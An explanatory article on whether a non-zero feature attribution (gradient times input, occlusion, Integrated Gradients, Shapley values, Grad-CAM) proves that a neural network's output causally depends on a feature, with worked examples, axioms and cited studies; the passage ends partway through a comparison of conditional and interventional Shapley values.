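# Whether a non-zero attribution shows that a feature plays a causal role in a model's output

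## What is a feature attribution, and what is a non-zero one said to show?

A feature attribution is a number meant to measure how much one part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The model is usually a neural network, a program that computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic, using weights tuned on examples. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and people cannot tell from reading them why it labelled a photograph "fireboat" or turned down a loan application. Attribution methods give a partial explanation by dividing the credit for one output among the parts of the input. A photograph gets one number per pixel, usually shown as a heat map, and a loan application gets one number per entry on the form.

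Developers use attribution scores to find faults in a network, and the scores can also help people who act on its output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network that detects a medical condition from an image, where the scores could show the doctor which part of the image led to the result.

A non-zero score is usually taken to mean that the pixel or form entry played a part in the output, and a zero score that it played none. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the documentation for the attribution library of PyTorch, a common framework for building networks, gives this reading. It states that a positive score means the input contributed positively, a negative score means it contributed negatively, and a zero score means it did not contribute. Whether this reading is correct depends on how the method calculates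 the score and on which of several meanings "played a part" has.

### The network as a function

Once training stops, a network's weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function $F$. It takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and returns a number, such as the score for the label "fireboat". A feature is one input variable, such as a pixel, a word, or a column of a table. Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features.

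Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define an attribution relative to a second input $x'$, the baseline, whose values stand for the absence of the features. They suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. The attribution is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$. This leaves "contribution" undefined, so its meaning depends on the attribution method. Four methods matter most here.

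### Four formulas

**Gradient times input** takes the slope of the output with respect to the feature, at the input in question, and multiplies it by the feature's value:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

**Occlusion** replaces one feature with its baseline value, leaves the rest alone, runs the network again and records the change:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{[x_i = x'_i]})$$

**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. It averages the slope for feature $i$ along the way and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has travelled:

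$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

**The Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the players who incurred it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a version for networks that uses a baseline. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and for any subset $S$ let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and all others their baseline values. Then

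$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

The features start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the output when feature $i$ switches, averaged over all possible orders of switching.

Gradient methods are still used because they take less computation. Occlusion needs one extra run of the network per feature, and an exact Shapley value needs a run for every subset of the features, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ features. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a paper on language models, counts runs the same way for experiments on the parts inside a network. It still uses gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as baselines, but warns that gradients can approximate causal effects poorly.

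The four methods can differ on whether a feature's score is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1. They calculate the scores for Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, and the other two rows follow from the formulas.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
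| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The smaller number, $x_1$, fixes the output, and the two gradient methods attribute the whole output to it. Occlusion assigns the full output to each feature, because resetting either one to zero would bring the output down to zero, so its scores add up to twice the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call it somewhat subjective to prefer Integrated Gradients over the Shapley value here. Even if it is, anyone who reads a non-zero score as proof of a role will reach opposite conclusions about $x_2$ depending on which method they use.

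### Slope and contribution

The formulas also differ from a plain slope, and a small financial example shows why that matters. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\, x_1 + 10\, x_2$$

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, where it returns almost ten times as much. Now suppose the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which the first investment contributed 105,000 and the second 10,000. (The paper misprints the second figure as 1,000, which doesn't match its total.) The ranking reverses, and the first investment accounts for most of the capital despite its lower return,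 because the investor put far more money into it.

Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions a global one. "Global" is slightly misleading, since both concern a single input. It means only that the contributions measure the full change from the baseline. A feature's contribution can also be zero when its slope is not. If the investor had put nothing into the first investment, its contribution would be zero, but its slope would still be 1.05.

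For a linear model, all four formulas give the same scores. Ancona and colleagues prove this for gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value agrees too, because switching a feature on changes the output by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are switched on. Neural networks are not linear, and the formulas can disagree on them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use the example of a one-feature function, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give 1, the amount the output has risen from the baseline.

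### The claim and its premises

In an appendix on the need for a baseline, Ancona and colleagues state the common reading that a feature with a non-zero attribution is, in general, "expected to play a role" in the model's output. They add that people also assign blame to a cause by comparing how a process turns out with and without it. This comparison requires running the process without the feature, but a feature can't be removed from current networks without retraining, so its absence is usually simulated with a baseline.

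Ancona and colleagues cite Sundararajan, Taly and Yan for the remark about blame. In their Remark 1, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan explain why the definition of attribution needs a baseline. They write that when people blame a cause, they implicitly use its absence as the baseline for comparing outcomes, and that in a deep network a single baseline input models this absence. They call this a "counterfactual intuition" and cite no study in the remark of how people assign blame. They also don't say there what a non-zero score implies, which Ancona and colleagues add.

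Neither paper sets out a formal argument. Spelled out, with the unstated steps filled in, it would go like this:

1. People blame an outcome on a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened had the cause been absent.
2. An attribution makes the same comparison for a network, setting the output with the feature against the output without it.
3. A trained network cannot run with one of its features missing, so a baseline value has to stand in for the absence.
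4. The baseline value is a fair stand-in: the output it produces is the output the network would have given without the feature.
5. This feature's attribution is not zero, so the comparison has turned up a difference.
6. Therefore the feature played a role in the output.

The first and third premises are in the text. The second is what the analogy with human blame amounts to, and it fits some methods much better than others. Occlusion makes exactly this comparison, removing feature $i$ while every other feature keeps its actual value. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path on which all the features change together, so it never makes this comparison. The Shapley value averages many comparisons, and this one has a weight of $1/n$, or 1/10,000 for the image of 100 by 100 pixels.

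Nobody states the fourth premise, and Ancona and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt it. A baseline has to be a legitimate input value, so the network processes a black pixel the same way whether it is part of the image or stands for a missing pixel.

The word "expected" can be read in two ways. If the sentence sets a requirement for good methods, it is close to the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the function ignores. If it describes the scores that methods actually give, it needs an argument, and the conclusion of that argument contains a term that nobody has yet defined.

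### Four things "a role" can mean

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask what it would mean for a feature to have no relevance at all, and find several definitions that are not equivalent. With one adjustment, their scheme gives four senses of "role". Here $x_{-i}$ denotes all the features except feature $i$, and $Y$ denotes the target, the real-world outcome that the network is meant to predict.

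| Sense of "role" | The feature has no such role when | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence | some function $g$ satisfies $F(x) = g(x_{-i})$ for every $x$ | the network |
| Difference to this output | $F(x)$ stays the same when $x_i$ moves to a named alternative value | the network, this input and the alternative |
| Information about the target | $X_i$ and $Y$ are statistically independent, either outright or once the other features are known | data on the features and the target |
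| Cause of the target | $P(Y \mid do(X_i = a))$ is the same for every value $a$ | an experiment, or a causal model of the world |

*Functional dependence* is the weakest of the claims about the network. It holds if there are two inputs that differ only in this feature and give different outputs, even if neither is the input the user is asking about.

The adjustment concerns *difference to this output*. The nearest definition in Raskutti and colleagues is local: a feature is irrelevant if the function does not depend on it in some small neighbourhood of the input. This definition misses the effects of larger changes. The function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ is flat around $x = 2$, so $x$ is irrelevant there by the local definition, although resetting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A claim about difference therefore has to specify the value the feature would have had instead. If that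 value stands for absence, the check becomes the but-for test from law: would the outcome have been different if this one cause had been absent and all else the same?

The toy network in the Captum documentation separates these two senses neatly. It has three features, and for inputs between 0 and 1 its weights boil down to

$$F(x) = 1 - 2 \max(0, x_3 - x_1) - (2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3)$$

The two terms that contain $x_1$ cancel whenever $x_3$ is larger than $x_1$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of −0.5922 on one of the two sample inputs and 0.0000 on the other. The function depends on $x_1$, but setting $x_1$ to its baseline of zero would not have changed the output on the second input. So "zero attribution means no contribution" is correct there if "no contribution" means that the feature made no difference to this output, but wrong if it means that the network does not use the feature.

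*Information about the target* is a statistical notion with two versions. A feature may be informative about $Y$ on its own, or it may add information that the other features do not already provide. Raskutti and colleagues show how much these can differ with an example of two independent fair coins, where $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of them lands heads. Either coin alone gives no information about $Y$, but it determines $Y$ once the other coin is known.

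A feature is a *cause of the target* if changing it in the world would change the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a network forecasts storms from a barometer reading. Its output depends on the reading, today's reading may well have changed today's forecast, and the reading carries information about the weather, but moving the needle by hand would not cause a storm.

Of these senses, an attribution by itself could support only the one about the model, because the four formulas contain the function, the input and the baseline, but no target or data about one. Raskutti and colleagues accordingly class Integrated Gradients as a method aimed at functional relevance, since its score does not depend on how features and target are distributed. Drawing a conclusion about the world from a score requires a further premise, that the network depends on a feature where the world does. *Learning Causal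 Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025), a robotics paper, takes this step. It reasonably treats a larger Integrated Gradients score as a sign of stronger influence on the model's output, but then uses the scores to estimate a probability distribution over causal structures.

Ancona and colleagues word their sentence more carefully, referring to a role in the model's output. This leaves two possible readings, that the output functionally depends on the feature or that the feature made a difference to this particular output. The comparison with blame suggests the second, because people blame a driver for a particular accident and hardly ever for the fact that driving can lead to accidents.

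### Why changing an input counts as an intervention

In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) give "cause" a precise meaning by treating a neural network as a structural causal model. Without such a definition, one might object that a network just does arithmetic, much as a calculator does, and nobody says that the 2 in "2 + 3" caused the 5. A structural causal model, in the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, consists of variables, an equation that computes each variable from others, and outside factors that the model does not explain. An intervention, written $do(x_i = a)$, replaces the equation for the variable $x_i$ with the constant $a$. The remaining equations then determine everything downstream.

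A network fits this description almost without effort. Each neuron is a function of the neurons in the layer before it, and the features themselves come from outside, from a camera or a form. By substituting one layer's equations into the next, Chattopadhyay and colleagues eliminate the hidden neurons until only an equation from features to output is left. Overwriting a pixel, or typing a different income into the form, is then an intervention in the full technical sense. Its effect at one particular input is what they call the individual causal effect:

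$$\text{ICE} = F(x_{[x_i = a]}) - F(x)$$

If $a$ is the baseline value, this quantity with its sign flipped is occlusion. If $a$ differs from $x_i$ by a tiny amount, dividing the quantity by that amount gives the slope.

Changing one feature leaves the others as they are. This also needs justification, because features are correlated in real data. Neighbouring pixels, for example, brighten and darken together because the same light falls on them. But the light is a common cause, and one pixel does not act on the next, so somebody could paint over a single spot without altering its surroundings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that in a feedforward network, an intervention on one feature does not change the distribution of the others. The result fails for networks that feed their own outputs back in as later inputs, because an early change affects everything that follows.

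This framing is now routine; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), for example, presents it as standard. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort causal questions into Pearl's three levels: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. Blaming a particular outcome on a cause is a claim at the third level, which is the hardest. A doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it, but a researcher can run a network again with a changed input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, for a small example, that the network has no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention together determine the output. Joshi and colleagues remain pessimistic about counterfactual claims in interpretability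 research, largely because researchers have to infer what a network's internal representations stand for. Input features don't require that inference, because a researcher can change a pixel directly and observe the output.

Intervening on inputs this way teaches us about the network. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) insist on this point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, though they admit it seems trivial. They distinguish an object's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an intervention changes only the entered values. If we change the income on an applicant's form, her actual income stays the same. To compute the effect on the output, we need to know that inputs cause outputs, but not how income, debts and defaults cause one another outside the computer.

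Occlusion changes one number and holds the others still, even if no real applicant could have produced the resulting form. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) instead adds a causal model of the applicant in front of the network, so that a change to one feature also changes the features that depend on it. In the paper's loan example, negative cashflow helps to determine whether the bank has unsecured exposure, so intervening on the first also changes the second before either reaches the network. In a case study of the US food assistance programme SNAP, ignoring such links more than doubled the median number of causes reported per prediction, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. The 14.9% figure is only as reliable as that model, which Strobel and colleagues take as given.

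## When does a non-zero score prove that the output depends on the feature?

If an attribution method satisfies the dummy axiom, a non-zero score proves that the output depends on the feature. This functional dependence is the only kind of role that follows from the score by logic alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call the axiom Sensitivity(b), but most later papers call it the dummy axiom. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) defines it, the axiom requires a score of zero for feature $i$ if changing $x_i$ alone never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. In game theory, a dummy is a player who adds nothing to any team, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) compares the rule to paying no salary to employees who do no work.

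Under the axiom, a feature that the function ignores gets a score of zero. So if a feature's score is not zero, the function must depend on it, meaning that there are two inputs that differ only in this feature and give different outputs. The argument from blame needed a baseline that fairly represents the feature's absence, but here the baseline could be random noise, because the conclusion concerns only the function. The size of the score doesn't matter either. If we multiplied every Integrated Gradients score by −7, the results would still satisfy the dummy axiom, and a non-zero score would still prove that the function depends on the feature.

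### The pair of inputs behind each score

If the occlusion score of feature $i$ is not zero, the model gives different outputs for the actual input and for a copy with feature $i$ reset to the baseline. These two inputs differ only in feature $i$, so the output depends on it.

A non-zero Integrated Gradients score means that the feature's average slope on the line from baseline to input is not zero, so the slope cannot be zero all along that line. Pick a point $z$ on the line where the slope exists and is not zero. That slope is the limit of

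$$\frac{F(z_{[z_i + h]}) - F(z)}{h}$$

as $h$ shrinks, where $z_{[z_i + h]}$ is $z$ with $h$ added to feature $i$. A limit other than zero means that the fraction is not zero for some small $h$, so $F(z_{[z_i + h]}) \neq F(z)$. Here the pair consists of two almost identical inputs somewhere between the baseline and the actual input.

A Shapley value with a baseline is a weighted average of the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, where $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. If all of the differences were zero, the average would be zero, so a non-zero score guarantees that at least one of them is not zero. The model therefore gives different outputs for two inputs that differ only in feature $i$, which has its actual value in one and its baseline value in the other.

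The last two pairs can be far from any real input. With a black baseline, a non-zero Integrated Gradients score may come from how the network responds to a pixel when the whole photograph is at a tenth of its brightness, and a non-zero Shapley value from how it responds when half the photograph's pixels are blacked out at random. Neither score guarantees that the output depends on that pixel in the original photograph. The pair for gradient times input stays closer, because it consists of the actual input and a slightly altered copy.

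The proofs also cover methods that average over many baselines, since an average can be non-zero only if at least one of its terms is. They don't cover methods that use the conditional value function (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), which replaces $v(S)$ with the average output over data that share the input's values for the features in $S$. With these methods, a feature that the network ignores can get a non-zero score because it is correlated with a feature that the network uses.

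For many networks, it is unsurprising that the output depends on a given feature. Training hardly ever leaves a weight at exactly zero, so an image network will normally depend on every pixel for at least some inputs. The inference is most useful when someone expects a feature to have no effect. For example, if a lender claims that its network ignores an applicant's postcode, a single exact non-zero score for the postcode refutes the claim.

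### Errors in the calculation

Software often reports an estimate $\hat{a}_i$ of the score. If the error is at most $\delta$, then $|\hat{a}_i| > \delta$ proves that the exact score is not zero. If $|\hat{a}_i| \le \delta$, the exact score may be zero. How much the error matters depends on its source.

Integrated Gradients replaces the integral by a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\hat{a}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

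If the function ignores the feature, every term is zero, so the sum is zero for any number of steps. A non-zero sum therefore still proves functional dependence. The approximation can give a small non-zero score to a feature that the function uses but whose exact score is zero. For example, for $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 2x_2)$ with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the slope for $x_1$ falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the line, so the exact score is 0. The sum is $-1/m$, which is −0.05 with 20 steps and about −0.003 with 300.

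Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$ and taking more steps if they do not. This check is sensible, but it only tests the total, so it can miss errors in individual scores that offset one another.

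The gradients themselves can also be wrong. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that $\max(x, y)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line $x = y$. Networks are full of such kinks, mostly from the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which bends at zero. Software returns a slope there anyway, and the common libraries use 0. Consider

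$$G(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - (x_1 - x_2)$$

This is zero for every input, so $G$ depends on neither feature. But on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, both ReLUs are exactly at their kinks, where the software sets their slopes to 0, so only the last term contributes to the gradient. The reported scores are −1 and +1, which add up to zero, so the recommended check would not detect the error. The example is contrived, and changing the input to $(1, 0.9)$ brings both scores to zero, but it shows that "exact" has to include the gradients.

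Sampling is a more common source of trouble. An exact Shapley value needs so many runs of the network that most software estimates it. One way is to draw random orders of switching the features on and average the changes, which is harmless here, because an ignored feature contributes a zero every time. KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, works differently. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes, it draws random subsets of the features and fits a linear regression to the outputs, choosing scores $\beta_1, \ldots, \beta_n$ that minimise

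$$\sum_{S \text{ drawn}} \Big( v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j - v(S) \Big)^2$$

while adding up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

Estimating Shapley values by regression on a sample of subsets can give a non-zero score to a feature that the function ignores. For example, let $F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2$, with input $(1, 1, 1)$ and a baseline of zeros. The exact Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Suppose the sample contains only the subsets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$. The output is 0 for both, so the regression sets $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0. The scores must add up to 1, so $x_3$ gets a score of 1. Adding the subset $\{1, 2\}$ lowers its score to 1/3, and the score reaches 0 when the sample contains all six non-empty proper subsets equally often.

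The error shrinks as the sample grows, and *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that the estimates converge to the exact values. A user with one finite sample still doesn't know how large the error is, but running the estimator again gives some idea. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared repeated runs on the same inputs. The median correlation between the two rankings of features was 0.997 for SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, and 0.944 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. Rankings this stable suggest that the large scores are reliable, but they are little help in determining whether a feature near the bottom has a score of exactly zero.

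Proving that the output depends on a feature requires a guaranteed bound on the feature's score, and *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute one. The algorithm divides the subsets of features into groups and works out, layer by layer, the network's lowest and highest possible outputs within each group. From these it calculates a lower and an upper limit for every Shapley value, then splits the groups further until the limits are close enough. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the score is certainly not zero and the network depends on the feature.

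On a network for handwritten digits, with each image divided into 64 patches, the algorithm found the exact values in 34 seconds, although there are more than $10^{19}$ subsets of patches. This was a favourable case because the network's output stayed constant across many of those subsets. On tables of data, the algorithm reached exact values for up to 25 features. For one table with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bring the error below 10% of the network's output, which is precise enough to certify large scores but not small ones. On three other tables with fewer than 60 features, it could not find tight limits. The exact problem is #P-hard, which computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard, so no method is likely to handle every large network.

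### Statistical significance

Several recent papers test Shapley-based scores for significance, which is mostly a different problem from whether a model's output depends on a feature. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) addresses the possibility that a high score reflects noise in the data rather than a real effect in the population. Its test accounts for the fact that the features were selected by their scores, since features picked for high scores tend to look important. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs a test of "no importance" for Shapley values in models of how a treatment's effect varies. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that no method existed for computing confidence intervals for the mean absolute or mean squared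 SHAP score, two common summaries of a feature's importance over a population, and sets out to estimate them.

The uncertainty in these tests comes from having a limited sample of people or cases. Functional dependence is a property of one fixed network, so the data used to train it don't matter. If the network learned to use a feature because of a coincidence in its training data, its output still depends on that feature. An exact non-zero score can therefore prove functional dependence even if it fails a significance test.

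### Zero scores for features the network uses

A zero score does not prove that the output is independent of the feature. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is flat at $x = 2$, so gradient times input gives zero there, although the function depends on $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues use this case to motivate the axiom Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Occlusion satisfies it by definition. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because features that equal their baseline values get zero and the scores must add up to the change in output, so the one feature that differs gets the whole change.

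Sensitivity(a) guarantees little in practice, because it applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature, and a real photograph differs from a black one in thousands of pixels. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients gave $x_2$ a score of zero, although resetting $x_2$ would bring the output down from 1 to 0. The line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ passes through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is the smaller number, so the slope for $x_2$ is zero. With $(1, 0)$ as the baseline, only $x_2$ would differ and Integrated Gradients would give it a score of 1.

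Positive and negative effects can also cancel, as in $x_1(1 - 2x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of zero. The Shapley value is also zero, because it averages the increase of 1 from switching $x_1$ on first and the decrease of 1 from switching it on after $x_2$. Occlusion gives −1, because resetting $x_1$ would move the output from −1 to 0. Raskutti and colleagues describe both kinds of cancellation. For a causal version of the Shapley value, they know of no general condition that rules out cancellation and no evidence that it is frequent, so how often it misleads people is an open question.

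A feature can also score zero because it already has its baseline value. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a blackbird. With a black baseline, the bird's black pixels score zero however much the network relies on them. Occlusion and the Shapley value also give these pixels zero, since resetting a black pixel to black changes nothing.

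### What the axioms single out

Sundararajan and colleagues combine the dummy axiom with completeness, linearity and implementation invariance. Under linearity, if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function with different weights. All path methods satisfy these axioms. A path method picks a curve $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes along it:

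$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i} \, \gamma_i'(t) \, dt$$

A straight line gives Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value averages over $n!$ paths, each of which moves one feature at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy the four axioms, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn show that the claim is false as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as well as rise. Without those assumptions, the axioms allow paths that double back. For the function $x_1 x_2$, one such path starts at $(0, 0)$, goes round the square through $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ back to $(0, 0)$, then passes through $(1, 0)$ again and ends at $(1, 1)$. It gives $x_1$ a score of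 −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2, which add up to the correct total, even though the function never falls on this square when $x_1$ rises.

They repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction. They extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along the kinks.

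Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this class, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle the choice by arguing that only the straight-line path, which Integrated Gradients uses, satisfies symmetry, meaning that it always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Lerma and Lucas found other paths that also do this, which are straight in the cases the symmetry axiom covers and curved elsewhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also required that scores stay the same when units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single monotone path that meets both requirements.

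Whether these extra axioms are desirable depends on the purpose. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients on $x_1^{100} x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 2. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of it, which they consider fairer. They still doubt that any single attribution method is best, and Sarpong and Commey likewise treat choosing a method as choosing axioms.

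This effort adds surprisingly little to the interpretation of a non-zero score. The dummy axiom is enough to prove that the function depends on the feature, and even the path round the square satisfies it. Occlusion isn't a path method, because it breaks completeness, as it did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Yet among occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, only occlusion gives non-zero scores that always mean replacing the feature at the actual input changes the output.

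## Which methods give non-zero scores to features the network ignores?

Several popular attribution methods violate the dummy axiom, so they can give a non-zero score to a feature that never affects the output. They include Grad-CAM, Shapley values with conditional expectations, LIME and guided backpropagation. The errors have different causes, and most of them remain even with exact computation.

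### Class activation maps

Image networks usually begin with layers of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture and produces a large number wherever the picture matches its pattern. These numbers form a coarse grid called an activation map. The last layers of the network combine many of these maps into a score for each label.

Class activation methods explain a label's score by adding up the activation maps, with more weight on the maps that matter more for that label. Grad-CAM, the best-known of them, gets these weights from slopes. Let $B^{(v)}$ be the $v$-th map, with $h \times w$ cells, and let $y$ be the label's score. Grad-CAM computes

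$$\alpha_v = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial B^{(v)}_{ij}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_v \alpha_v B^{(v)}_{ij}\Big)$$

and enlarges the grid of scores $a_{ij}$ to the size of the picture.

The error comes from using a single number, $\alpha_v$, for a whole map. Suppose a map has two cells, with values 3 (top) and 5 (bottom), and the output equals the top cell's value. The output's slopes with respect to the two cells are 1 and 0, so $\alpha_v$ is their average, 1/2, and the cells' scores are 1.5 and 2.5. The bottom cell gets the higher score, although it doesn't affect the output.

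Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the same error in a realistic network. They modified VGG16, a standard image network, so that its last activation maps had 14 rows of cells, and permanently set to zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. The cells in the top five rows also depend on pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels (24%) could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet photographs, the network had the correct label among its top five for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for a version without this restriction.

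They then made two sets of 100 images. Each image showed two animals of the same kind, one in the part the network could use and one in the part it could not. They made the first set by pasting together strips of two photographs, and the second by having an image generator draw one animal stacked on another. They measured how much of each heat map fell in the unused part by dividing the norm of the scores there (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of the whole map.

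| Method | Pasted photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Because of the square root, these percentages are not shares of a total. A uniform heat map would get 49%, the square root of 24%, so EigenCAM did no better than that at avoiding the unused region. Grad-CAM did much better, but its scores there were still far from zero.

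Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters and no connection to the lower half of the picture, the expected Grad-CAM score in that half is positive wherever the picture is not black. This is weaker evidence than the trained network provides, because the weights $\alpha_v$ are random before training. Their sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, which makes the average positive.

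HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying each cell by its own slope instead of the map's average slope. In the two-cell example it gives 3 and 0. But it also gave zero to pixels that the network could use, which made up more than a third of the image. When HiResCAM enlarges the grid, the nine disconnected rows of cells cover the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the output.

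Grad-CAM can highlight a pixel whether or not the network uses it, so its heat map is poor evidence that the network depends on a highlighted pixel. Someone who infers this from the heat map will still usually be right, because an ordinary network normally depends on every pixel for at least some inputs.

### Shapley values with conditional expectations

Many versions of the Shapley value calculate $v(S)$ by averaging over data instead of using a single baseline, and there are two ways to do it:

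$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The interventional version keeps the input's values for the features in $S$ and takes the rest from randomly chosen records. The conditional version averages only over records that match the input on every feature in $S$.

Janzing and colleagues compare the two on the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In their data $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input $(1, 1)$, the calculation goes as follows:

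| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $v$ with $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| $v$ with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 1/4 | 0 |

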